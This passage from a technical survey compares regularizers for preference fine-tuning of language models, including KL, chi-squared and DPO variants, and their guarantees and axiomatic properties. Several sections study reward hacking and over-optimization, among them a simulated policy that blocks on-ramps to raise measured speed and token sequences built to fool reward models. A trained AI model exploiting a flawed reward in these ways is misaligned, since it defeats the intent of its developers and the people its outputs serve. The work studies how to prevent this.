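The last column matters because many datasets contain only one judgment per pair, which makes the observed share 100%. Under every loss in the table except IPO's, the best margin is then infinite for any β, so the penalty no longer restrains the policy. Yang and colleagues summarize work by Fisch and others in which DPO's implied rewards grow without limit and even preferred responses can end up with almost no probability.

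Zhou and colleagues also treat the loss as a separate part and allow choice probabilities of the form F(r_i − r_j) for an increasing F, including models in which raters sometimes decline to choose. They prove that any strictly increasing function of the negative margin can be written as part of a proper loss for any such F, so the loss need not be convex. As the table shows, training with the exponential loss learns half the log odds from the data whichever F the developer chose, so training doesn't necessarily recover that F.

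f-DPO and f-PO are easy to confuse. f-DPO, from *Beyond Reverse KL*, changes the regularizer and therefore the optimal policy. *f-PO* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the KL-regularized optimum as the target and uses an f-divergence to measure how far the policy is from it. With unlimited capacity and perfect optimization, every choice of f in f-PO leads to the same policy. The general version of f-PO needs a reward model and several responses per prompt. The simpler version for pairs replaces the rewards with a fixed label, and Kim and colleagues point out that it loses the guarantee.

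A shared optimum matters less when the network can't represent it. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proves that DPO then finds the reward function closest to the true one among those the network can express. Closeness is the KL divergence between true and predicted choice probabilities, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. This measure changes with the loss and with the mix of pairs.

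Kim and colleagues compared the two kinds of change on a dialogue dataset, starting from the same fine-tuned version of Pythia-2.8B. They used GPT-4 to compare the generated responses with the dataset's preferred ones. Their own loss, SBA, has a parameter that controls how heavily it weights pairs with large margins.

| Method | Change from DPO | Win rate | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | None | 48.5% | 2.80 |
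| f-DPO, forward KL | Regularizer | 34.5% | 3.35 |
| f-DPO, Jensen–Shannon | Regularizer | 52.0% | 2.72 |
| KLIEP | Loss | 48.5% | 2.90 |
| LSIF | Loss | 50.5% | 2.91 |
| SBA | Loss | 57.0% | 3.01 |

Each of the two alternative regularizers improved either quality or variety but worsened the other. The three alternative losses increased variety without lowering the win rate. These losses share DPO's ideal optimum, so their differences come from finite data, limited capacity and incomplete optimization. A different loss can also be combined with a different regularizer. Using SBA with the forward KL margin raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.5%. A better result from a new loss is therefore not evidence for a new regularizer, and comparisons of regularizers should hold the loss fixed.

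### How far tractability narrows the choice

Direct training takes little compute when the reward gap between two responses depends only on their own probabilities under the policy and the reference. The f-divergences and the Bregman divergences built from Σ φ(π_i) both meet this condition, and both are sums with one term per response. When there are at least four responses, any convex, differentiable regularizer that meets the condition must have this form.

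To see this, take responses i and j and hold the probability of a third response, k, at a small fixed value. The reward gap between i and j is the gap between i and k plus the gap between k and j. The first depends only on π_i and the second only on π_j. Therefore

∂_iΩ − ∂_jΩ = u_i(π_i) − u_j(π_j)

for some functions u_i. Integrating each u_i recovers Ω as a sum of one term per response, up to a constant. Sum form, which earlier theorems took as an assumption, thus follows from a practical need.

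Direct training on preference pairs is harder with the regularizer exp(KL) − 1. The reward gap is then DPO's margin multiplied by exp(KL). This factor depends on the whole policy, so it does not cancel, and a developer would have to estimate it separately for each prompt.

The slope of each term must also fall to minus infinity at zero, by the argument that Pipano and colleagues use for f. This excludes squared Euclidean distance, chi-squared and total variation, though chi-squared meets the condition if a KL term is added, as in chi-squared preference optimization. If the developer also requires the data-processing inequality, that leaves only the f-divergences with a convex generator whose slope is infinite at zero.

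That is still a large family, which includes KL, forward KL, Jensen–Shannon and every positive combination of them. Among the Tsallis relative entropies, with generator (t^q − t)/(q − 1), direct training works for q between 0 and 1 and in the limit q = 1, which is KL, but fails for every q above 1.

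## Which regularizer protects against errors in the reward?

A developer who trains directly on preference pairs can use the chi-squared divergence only with a KL term. But researchers who study errors in the reward tend to recommend chi-squared over KL to prevent over-optimization, in which the learned reward keeps rising during training while the quality of the responses falls. A reward model has to extrapolate to responses unlike those that people compared. Some of its estimates are too high, and training shifts probability toward those responses.

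### A penalty as a worst case over errors

Let e_i be the error in the measured reward r_i of response i, so that the true reward is r_i − e_i. The policy's expected measured reward then exceeds its expected true reward by Σ π_i e_i. A cautious developer could list the errors that seem possible and choose the policy whose expected true reward is highest in the worst case. Using any closed convex regularizer is equivalent to doing this for some set of errors.

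To find the set, treat the error as a reward and let V(e) be the highest regularized score that any policy p could get from it:

V(e) = max over p of [Σ p_i e_i − βΩ(p)].

By conjugacy, βΩ(π) is the supremum of Σ π_i e_i − V(e) over all e. Adding a constant to every e_i raises both terms equally, so considering only errors with V(e) = 0 leaves the supremum unchanged. The penalty βΩ(π) is therefore the largest overstatement Σ π_i e_i that any error with V(e) ≤ 0 can cause, and the regularized objective is the policy's expected true reward under the worst such error. The condition V(e) ≤ 0 means that the error overstates no policy's expected reward by more than that policy's penalty.

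Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, derive these sets for KL and for a family that includes Tsallis entropy. For KL, the condition is

Σ ref_i exp(e_i/β) ≤ 1,

and the worst error for a given policy is e_i = β log(π_i/ref_i). In the running example, with rewards (0, 1, 1) and β = 1, the worst error for the optimal policy is (−0.620, 0.380, 0.380). It makes all three true rewards equal to 0.620, which is also the optimal regularized score. If the actual error is anywhere in the set, the policy's expected true reward is at least 0.620.

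For an entropy bonus, the condition becomes Σ exp(e_i/β) ≤ 1. No e_i can be positive, so the set contains only underestimates of the reward. KL from a uniform reference leads to the same optimal policy, but its set also includes overestimates, so its regularized score gives a different guarantee. Brekelmans and colleagues use this difference to explain why earlier work seemed to show that entropy-regularized training was not robust even to the reward it was trained on.

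### Errors with bounded variance

We can also start from the errors and derive the regularizer. Suppose the errors average zero under the reference and have a standard deviation of at most σ there. With t_i = π_i/ref_i, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Σ π_i e_i = Σ ref_i (t_i − 1) e_i ≤ σ √(Σ ref_i (t_i − 1)²) = σ√χ².

Here χ² is Σ π_i²/ref_i − 1, which is twice the divergence with generator (t − 1)²/2. The two sides are equal when the errors are proportional to t_i − 1 and have standard deviation σ, so the regularizer for this set of errors is exactly σ√χ².

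Because of the square root, the best policy changes abruptly as σ varies. In the running example, the measured reward has a standard deviation of 0.5 under the reference. If σ is above 0.5, the best policy is the reference, and if it is below 0.5, response 1 loses all its probability. With the ordinary penalty (β/2)χ², the policy changes gradually as β varies. This penalty equals the largest value of σ√χ² − σ²/(2β) over all σ, so it allows for errors of any size but gives less weight to large ones.

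Other assumptions about the errors lead to other penalties. If every error is at most c in size, the improvement over the reference can be overstated by at most 2c times the total variation distance. If the errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the overstatement is at most σ√(2KL).

KL and chi-squared differ most on rare responses. For a response with a reference probability of one in a million, KL's condition at β = 0.1 allows an overestimate of at most 0.1 × log(1,000,000), or about 1.4. Chi-squared requires only that the standard deviation of the error be at most 0.1, which allows an overestimate as large as 100. Its assumption is therefore much weaker for the responses on which a reward model usually has the least data.

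### A reward that correlates with the true one

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes only that the measured and true rewards have a positive correlation ρ under a base policy, which serves as the reference. It defines reward hacking as optimizing such a measured reward and getting a lower true reward than the base policy does. In a traffic simulation, for example, a high average speed goes with short journeys as long as people drive normally. A policy trained to raise average speed made its cars block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved faster while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

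Their main theorem is a lower bound on the true improvement over the base policy. If we divide each improvement by the standard deviation of that reward under the base policy, then

true improvement ≥ (1/ρ) [measured improvement − √((1 − ρ²)χ²)].

The proof starts by scaling both rewards to mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The measured reward is then ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder uncorrelated with the true reward. The previous argument limits how much this remainder can contribute.

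A stronger requirement singles out chi-squared: training must never reduce the expected value of any true reward that correlates positively with the measured reward. The change in expected true reward equals the covariance, under the reference, between t_i and the true reward. So t_i − 1 must be a positive multiple of the measured reward minus its mean. Otherwise, some true reward has positive covariance with the measured reward but negative covariance with t_i. Among f-divergences with strictly convex, differentiable generators, only chi-squared ensures this whenever all probabilities stay positive. With the generator (t − 1)²/2, the expected true reward increases by the covariance of the two rewards divided by β.

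For example, suppose three responses have reference probabilities (0.5, 0.49, 0.01), measured rewards (0, 1, 6) and true rewards (0, 1, 0). The correlation between measured and true rewards under the reference distribution is about 0.60.

| Policy | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.010 | 0.49 |
| KL, β = 1 | 0.085 | 0.227 | 0.688 | 0.23 |
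| Chi-squared, β = 1 | 0.225 | 0.711 | 0.065 | 0.71 |

Even when β is tuned for each regularizer, the best KL policy has an expected true reward of about 0.55, while the best chi-squared policy reaches 0.89. Chi-squared still needs a large enough β. When β is below 0.55, the policy gives response 1 zero probability, and lowering β further reduces the true reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments. In tasks with many steps, they also compared penalizing changes in the policy's actions in each state with penalizing changes in how often it visits each state-action pair. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty.

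| Environment | Base policy | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, visits | Chi-squared, visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Same as actions | Same as actions |

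Chi-squared did better than KL in all four multi-step environments when the penalty applied to visits, but in only one of them when it applied to actions. In the insulin task, switching from actions to visits mattered far more than switching divergences, because small changes in each dose could add up to dangerous glucose levels. For a language model that gives a single response, penalizing visits is equivalent to penalizing actions. In that setting, chi-squared's advantage was 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across KL runs. A larger reward model supplied the "true" reward in that test, so the comparison did not measure human approval directly.

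### Preference data with limited coverage

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, study training on a fixed set of preference pairs. They measure how well the data cover a policy by

C(π) = Σ π_i²/ref_i,

averaged over prompts, which is the same as 1 + χ². A policy that always gives a response with reference probability 0.01 has a coefficient of 100.

χPO combines chi-squared with KL, using the generator (t − 1)²/2 + t log t. The chi-squared term protects against errors, and the KL term makes direct training possible. The main change to DPO is replacing log t with t + log t in the margin, which takes one line of code. The weight on the KL term can be much smaller without affecting the guarantee, but it cannot be zero. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) uses the same mixture when raters also give numerical scores.

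The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- Both responses in each pair come from the reference policy.
- People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with rewards between 0 and R.
- The network can represent the optimal policy under the mixed penalty.
- No policy that the network can represent implies a reward gap above V.

Given n pairs and a suitable β, the trained policy's expected reward falls short of any comparison policy's by at most a constant times

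V exp(2R) √(C(π*) log(N/δ) / n),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here π* is the comparison policy and N is the number of policies the network can represent. Only the coverage of π* matters. For DPO, the corresponding bounds depend on the worst-covered policy that the network can represent.

The proof uses the same inequality as before. Fitting the preferences makes the average squared error in reward gaps, ε², small under the reference. For another policy π, the average error can grow to about ε√C(π), but the penalty subtracts about βC(π). The difference, ε√C(π) − βC(π), is never more than ε²/(4β), so the bound does not depend on the trained policy's coverage, C(π). A KL penalty cannot cancel the error this way, because C(π) can be large when KL is small. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to 1% increases KL from 0 to only 0.08, but increases C(π) from 1 to about 101.

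Choosing β is harder, because the best value depends on C(π*), which the developer does not know. If the developer chooses β without using C(π*), the bound contains C(π*) instead of √C(π*). The guarantee also relies on the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can have a comparable guarantee for arbitrary preferences, which may be cyclic.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with four responses. A safe response has reward ½ and reference probability ½. Two rare responses each have reference probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of pairs in the data. One of them has reward 1 and the other has reward 0, but the developer doesn't know which. The last response has reward 0 and takes the remaining probability. With n = 1,000, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, so training may pick the wrong one as the best. If it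 does, training with KL at β = 0.05 puts 96% of the probability on the rare response with reward 0, while training with the mixed penalty puts 0.5% there. Raising β to 0.15 would help KL here, since the safe response would then get 94%. Huang and colleagues also construct a more complicated example in which no β works well.

They also compared the methods on TL;DR summaries, using a one-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as the judge.

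| β | Epochs | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO tolerated long training and a small β much better than DPO. But at the standard setting, one epoch with β = 0.05, the difference was within the margin of error. The same β also makes the mixed penalty stronger than KL alone, so part of the difference at small β may come from the strength of the penalty and not its shape.

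### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail badly when extreme errors in the reward are too common. A reward is heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. With such a reward, a policy can have an arbitrarily high expected measured reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

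For example, suppose the measured reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference, for every t ≥ 1, so its average is 1.5. Suppose we then raise the probability of exceeding some large threshold t to 10/t, without changing the relative probabilities within each side of the threshold.

| Threshold | Reference probability | New probability | Average measured reward | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
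| 10³ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻² | 16.5 | 0.15 | 10⁵ |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 16.5 | 0.0003 | 10⁸ |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻⁸ | 16.5 | 0.0000004 | 10¹¹ |

If the extreme rewards are mistakes and those responses are no better than average, none of these policies improves the true reward. Yet a higher threshold produces the same measured improvement with a smaller KL divergence. If the probability of exceeding t were exp(−t), the same improvement would require a KL divergence of about 10 at every threshold.

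Under the worst-case reading, KL fails here because its condition on errors requires the average of exp(e_i/β) to be finite, and for a heavy-tailed error it is infinite at every β. Chi-squared needs only a finite variance, which this example has, but it can also fail if the tail is heavier. If the probability that the error exceeds t is 1/t^1.5, the variance is infinite, and the chi-squared penalty for the same change shrinks toward zero as the threshold t rises.

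Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1 limits the reward gain when the tails are heavy but shrink like exp(−t^θ) for some θ between 0 and 1. At order 2 the Rényi divergence is log(1 + χ²), so limiting either it or the χ² divergence limits the other. In tests with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with token sequences chosen to fool the reward model, higher-order penalties kept the measured reward closer to the true one than KL did.

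A light-tailed reward error is not enough to make KL regularization safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that reducing β makes the true reward grow without limit if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper bound. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and finds that optimization can then be harmful even with a light-tailed error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) had linked harm to heavy-tailed errors.

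Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used the larger one to score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores looked approximately normal, and so did the larger model's scores for the Llama responses. The larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

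Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. The highest-scoring one scored only about 1.9 above the chat model's average, and its probability under the chat model was about exp(−1340). Producing it 1% of the time would increase the KL divergence by 13.35 and the average measured reward by about 0.02. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, but they measure the reward rather than its error. Kwa and colleagues warn that future rewards may have heavier tails, and that current errors are probably not independent of quality.

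### An entropy bonus without a reference

An entropy bonus provides little protection because it does not distinguish between responses the reference model often produces and ones it almost never produces. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* tested an entropy bonus, adjusted for response length, on Pythia models with 1 and 2.8 billion parameters trained to write TL;DR summaries. The training was online, so the policy kept generating new responses for the reward model to score.

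At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which worked well with a KL penalty, the smaller model over-optimized at every entropy coefficient tested. At 10⁻⁷, it won about 50% of comparisons against the reference summaries, up from 30–35% before reinforcement learning. But it did equally well without the entropy bonus, so the bonus did not explain the improvement. The larger model never beat its starting point, even at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸.

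Entropy rose in the runs that over-optimized and fell or stayed steady in the successful ones. An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading probability to unfamiliar text, where the reward model is least reliable. The KL penalty worked better, but only with careful tuning, because a small change in its coefficient could also cause over-optimization and the right value differed between models.

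The study also shows that SimPO, which trains on preference pairs without a reference model, corresponds to entropy-regularized RL with a length-adjusted coefficient and an added target margin. Its success suggests that a fixed dataset and a target margin can provide some of the stability that a reference model otherwise would, but online training has neither the dataset nor the margin.

### The case for keeping KL

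There is still little evidence that chi-squared works better for language models. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* reports a failed attempt to reproduce χPO's stability over several epochs, and Laidlaw and colleagues found only a small difference in their language model test.

Chi-squared also limits the probability of rare responses that really are better. If the measured rewards (0, 1, 6) in the earlier three-response example were correct, then at β = 1 the KL policy would have an expected true reward of 4.35 and the chi-squared policy only 1.10. A developer who trusts the reward, for instance because a program checks the answers, has less reason to accept this lower reward.

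Long responses make chi-squared harder to use. When tokens are independent, 1 + χ² multiplies from token to token. If χ² is 0.1 for each token, then C(π) for a 100-token response is 1.1^100, or about 13,800, and the bound for χPO would require thousands of times as many preference pairs as for a well-covered policy. KL would be at most 9.5. Chi-squared is also harder to estimate from samples, because it averages probability ratios, which a few responses can dominate, while KL averages their logarithms.

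A developer can also correct the reward and keep KL. Bounding the reward rules out the extreme form of the heavy-tail problem. Another option is pessimism, which lowers each estimated reward by an amount that reflects its uncertainty, so that poorly covered responses are favored less. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves that with KL and pessimistic estimates, the data need to cover only the optimal policy, and the amount of data needed to come within ε of the best score grows like 1/ε. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) proves a similar result for forward KL.

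The same analysis by Zhao and colleagues shows that penalties with a strongly convex generator, such as chi-squared, can reach that rate without pessimism or good coverage. However, these results measure success by the regularized score, so the target changes with the penalty. A policy with a nearly optimal regularized score can still fall well short of the best true reward.

Without pessimism, KL regularization can have a weak guarantee or fail. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) describes a guarantee for learning from preferences that worsens by a factor exponential in the range of rewards divided by β. For a range of 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is exp(10), or about 22,000. The paper also constructs a one-step problem in which KL without pessimism fails when the data cover only the optimal policy.

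Changing the strength of a KL penalty does not always help. *ARMOR* (2026) continued training language models from the point where over-optimization appeared, using the best model so far as the reference. With a penalty strength of β = 0.1, performance improved briefly before training became unstable, and β = 1 penalized useful and harmful changes alike.

The path that training takes can matter as much as the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared lowering β with repeatedly resetting the reference to the latest policy. In theory, the two have the same effect. They reached a similar measured reward, but resetting the reference led to a much higher true reward. Both used KL, so the choice of divergence cannot explain the difference.

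## Do social choice axioms single out a regularizer?

People who compare a model's responses often disagree, and training has to turn their judgments into one policy. Social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions, tests voting rules against axioms. *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero, 2026) applies this approach to fine-tuning by treating each training method as a voting rule that turns people's preferences and a reference policy into a new policy. Most of the axioms for such a rule restrict how it combines preferences, rather than which regularizer it uses.

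### Two ways to handle a preference cycle

Suppose 60% of people prefer response A to B, 80% prefer B to C, and 55% prefer C to A. Standard reward learning ranks responses by average win rate, a voting rule called the Borda count. If all pairs are equally common, B ranks first with 60%, followed by A with 52.5% and C with 37.5%. The fitted Bradley–Terry rewards are then about 0 for A, 0.20 for B and −0.41 for C.

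Preparing the data differently can change the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers keep only the majority's choice for each pair, so the reward model ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In this cycle each response wins one contest, so the rewards are equal and fine-tuning with a KL penalty returns the reference policy.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proposes NLHF, a method that does not use a reward. It searches for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Social choice theorists call such a policy a maximal lottery, and machine learning researchers call it the von Neumann winner (*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, 2026). If two players each choose a policy and compete for people's approval, it is a Nash equilibrium for both to choose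 this one, which means that neither can gain by switching.

When majority preferences among three responses form a cycle, the equilibrium gives each response a probability proportional to the majority margin between the other two. The margins here are 20 points for A over B, 60 for B over C and 10 for C over A, so A gets 66.7%, C gets 22.2%, and B, the Borda winner, gets the least at 11.1%. Every response beats this policy exactly half the time.

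Munos and colleagues present a similar cycle in which a tiny change in the population switches the reward-maximizing policy from one response to another but barely moves the equilibrium. Their comparison leaves out the regularizer, and with a KL penalty the reward-based policy would also change gradually.

### The regularized preference game

Let P_ij be the share of people who prefer response i to j, with P_ii = ½. In the KL-regularized game, one player chooses π to maximize

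Σ π_i ρ_j P_ij − β KL(π‖π_ref) + β KL(ρ‖π_ref),

and the opponent chooses ρ to minimize it. Write w_i = Σ P_ij π_j for the probability that response i beats one drawn from π. At equilibrium both players use the same policy, which satisfies

π_i = ref_i exp(w_i/β) / Z.

This is the usual KL policy with win rates as rewards, except that the rewards now depend on the policy.

Munos and colleagues prove that this equilibrium exists and is unique. Uniqueness doesn't depend on KL. Suppose π and ρ were different equilibrium policies under some strictly convex penalty Ω. A policy beats itself half the time, and strict convexity makes each policy the only best reply to itself. Therefore

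½ − βΩ(π) > P(ρ beats π) − βΩ(ρ),
½ − βΩ(ρ) > P(π beats ρ) − βΩ(π).

When we add these inequalities, the penalties cancel. The two win probabilities sum to 1, so we get 1 > 1, which is a contradiction. In *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) accordingly let users of their evaluation method choose any smooth, strongly convex penalty, and suggest a squared one.

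The table shows both methods applied to the cycle with a uniform reference. Bradley–Terry rewards are log odds and the game's payoffs are probabilities, so the same β does not give the same regularization strength in both columns.

| β | Reward learning with KL: A, B, C | KL-regularized game: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35%, 42%, 23% | 34%, 35%, 31% |
| 0.1 | 11%, 88%, 0.2% | 48%, 36%, 16% |
| 0.01 | 0%, 100%, 0% | 67%, 14%, 19% |
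| Limit at 0 | 0%, 100%, 0% | 67%, 11%, 22% |

At β = 1 the game also favors B. A strong penalty keeps the opponent close to the reference, so w_i is approximately the win rate against the reference, which is a Borda score.

### Which axioms does regularization help with?

Social choice theory has uniqueness theorems for both maximal lotteries and the Borda count. Brandl and colleagues proved in 2016 that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule satisfying a pair of consistency axioms, and *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) gives a related characterization. Maskin's *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* weakens the social choice version of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) so that a rule can reflect how strongly people feel. The Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this weaker condition together with several standard axioms. None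 of these theorems involves a regularizer.

*Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences*, an ICML 2026 paper, includes a regularizer and proves that regularization improves the axiomatic properties of the von Neumann winner, while the Borda rule still fails key axioms. It concludes that developers should prefer algorithms that compute the von Neumann winner.

Regularization can't correct Borda's failure to follow majority rule. Suppose 55% of people rank the responses A, B, C, another 35% rank them B, C, A, and 10% rank them C, B, A. A beats both B and C by 55 to 45, but B has the highest average win rate, 67.5%, because it beats C by 90 to 10. Reward learning therefore gives B the highest reward. With any f-divergence penalty whose generator is smooth and strictly convex, fine-tuning then multiplies B's probability by a larger factor than A's, unless both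 fall to zero.

The game favors A only when the penalty is weak. With a uniform reference and a KL penalty, B is more likely than A whenever β exceeds about 0.18. Regularization therefore helps satisfy some axioms but makes others harder to satisfy.

Ma and colleagues summarize results by Ezgi Korkmaz, also from ICML 2026, showing that the KL-regularized equilibrium satisfies IIA, population consistency, a regularized form of Pareto optimality, and approximate strategy-proofness, which limits what people can gain by misreporting their preferences. They add that these properties need not hold for every strongly convex regularizer. A uniqueness theorem would have to rule out every regularizer other than KL, and Ma and colleagues report no such theorem.

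We can test how much natural versions of three of these axioms restrict the regularizer. Population consistency requires that if two groups would each produce the same policy, the combined population also produces it. Every strictly convex penalty satisfies this axiom. If π does at least as well against itself as any other policy does against it in each group, the same holds in the combined population, because the combined preference shares are averages of the groups' shares.

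Pareto optimality normally forbids a rule from choosing a response if everyone prefers some other one. Training with a KL penalty violates this at every β, because the trained policy keeps some probability on every response that the reference allows. A weaker version requires that if everyone prefers i to j, training must multiply i's probability by a larger factor than j's. When each person has a consistent ranking, i has the higher win rate against any policy, so every f-divergence with a smooth, strictly convex generator satisfies this version as long as no probability reaches zero.

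Squared Euclidean distance can fail this test. Suppose everyone ranks three responses in the same order, and their reference probabilities, from best to worst, are 68%, 2% and 30%. With half the squared distance as the penalty and β = 10, the second response falls from 2% to 1.3%, a loss of 36%, while the worst response loses 7% of its probability.

The answer for IIA depends on which version is used. Luce's condition, applied to removing a response, fails even under KL. In the cycle with a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the odds of A to B are 1.34. Removing C raises them to 2.72 because it changes the win rates of A and B.

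KL does satisfy a version in which the odds of two responses depend only on their reference probabilities and the gap between their win rates against the policy:

π_i/π_j = (ref_i/ref_j) exp((w_i − w_j)/β).

This version selects KL when there are at least three responses and the policy must equal the reference whenever all win rates are equal. Any sufficiently small gaps in win rates occur for some set of preferences, so the odds must again satisfy Cauchy's equation. Win rates can't differ by more than 1, so the result determines the regularizer only at policies that some equilibrium can reach. It also assumes that win rates against the policy are the right rewards.

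### Monotonicity, involvement and the order of training

Holliday and colleagues compare three rules that all use a KL penalty. Proportional Borda multiplies the reference policy by an exponential in the Borda score, DPO uses Bradley–Terry rewards in place of the Borda score, and NLHF uses the KL-regularized game.

| Rule | Monotonicity | Involvement | Commutativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional Borda | Yes | Yes | Yes |
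| DPO | Yes | No | Yes |
| NLHF | Only if β ≥ 3/8 | No | No |

Monotonicity requires that when someone moves a response up in their ranking, its probability doesn't fall. The cycle shows how a maximal lottery can break this rule. If support for A over B rises from 60% to 70%, A's probability falls from 66.7% to 54.5%. The larger margin makes B a weaker reply to A, so C, which still beats A, gains probability.

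A strong penalty prevents this by limiting how far the opponent can react. The threshold is 3/8 for arbitrary preferences and 1/8 when everyone ranks all the responses. Munos and colleagues used 0.008 in their reported experiments, far below either value. For any fixed number of responses and a reference that gives each of them nonzero probability, a strong enough squared Euclidean penalty also ensures monotonicity when everyone compares every pair, so the mechanism is not specific to KL.

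The involvement axiom requires that adding a person who ranks a response first doesn't lower its probability, and that adding one who ranks it last doesn't raise it. In an example from CoVal, an OpenAI dataset of human rankings, adding someone who ranked a response first reduced its probability under DPO from 87% to 27%. That person's ranking of the other responses also affected the fitted rewards, and it raised another response's reward relative to that of their first choice. With β = 0.1, the log odds between the two responses changed by ten times as much as their relative reward. Proportional Borda satisfies involvement with the same kind of regularizer, so the failure comes from how DPO combines preferences.

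CoVal has 1,399 sets of rankings, and in each set an average of about 17 people ranked four responses. Holliday and colleagues looked at the sensitive sets, those in which one person could change a probability by at least one percentage point. Under NLHF, about 5% of these contained a monotonicity failure at β = 0.01, and none did at β = 0.1. DPO at β = 0.1 violated involvement in about 14–20% of its sensitive sets, depending on the reference model.

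Commutativity requires that training on two sets of preferences in succession give the same policy in either order. NLHF fails this at every β because the win rates in the second round depend on the policy from the first round. In one CoVal example with β = 0.01, reversing the order of training on two groups' preferences changed which response received nearly all the probability.

For methods that turn each set of preferences into a fixed reward, commutativity does restrict the regularizer. Among f-divergences with strictly convex generators whose slope f′ takes every real value, only KL satisfies it for all rewards and references. Let h be the inverse of f′, set β = 1, and consider a response with rewards u and v in the two rounds. Equal results in both orders require

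h(u − λ₁) h(v − λ₂) = h(v − μ₁) h(u − μ₂),

where the λs and μs are the multipliers that make the probabilities sum to one in each order. If the response is rare enough, u and v can vary without noticeably changing the multipliers, so h(u − λ₁)/h(u − μ₂) cannot depend on u. Changing the other responses' rewards in v moves the gap between λ₁ and μ₂ through a range of values. A shift by any amount in that range therefore multiplies h by a constant. This makes h exponential, and the divergence is KL.

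Commutativity is weaker than composition, which also requires two rounds to give the same result as a single round with the rewards added. Both allow Bregman divergences as long as no probability reaches zero.

### Can a preference game match preference shares?

*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies unregularized games with payoff Ψ(P_ij) for some function Ψ. It shows that a response preferred by a majority to every other response gets all the probability exactly when Ψ(t) is at least Ψ(½) for t above ½ and less than Ψ(½) for t below it. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the response with the highest reward is such a winner if there are no ties. A payoff that matches preference shares must therefore violate this condition.

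Shi and colleagues then prove that no smooth, learnable Ψ guarantees a unique equilibrium that matches a target policy, even under Bradley–Terry. With only two responses, Ψ(t) = (1 − t)(2t − 1)² gives an equilibrium that matches every preference split except 50:50, where every policy is an equilibrium. If 70% prefer the first response, the payoffs are Ψ(0.7) = 0.048 and Ψ(0.3) = 0.112, and the equilibrium policy is 70:30.

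There is a short proof of the impossibility for five or more responses if Ψ is continuous from 0 to 1. When the first player has only one optimal policy and it contains no zeros, every reply by the opponent must lead to the same payoff. For Bradley–Terry shares, this means that

Σ_i π_i Ψ(π_i/(π_i + π_j))

is the same for every j. Compare two replies, j and k, while moving probability among the other responses. The sums can remain equal only if

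x [Ψ(x/(x + π_j)) − Ψ(x/(x + π_k))] = a + bx

for some a and b that don't depend on x. As x approaches zero, the left side vanishes, so a = 0. The bracket also vanishes, so b = 0. Ψ must therefore be constant, which makes every policy an equilibrium.

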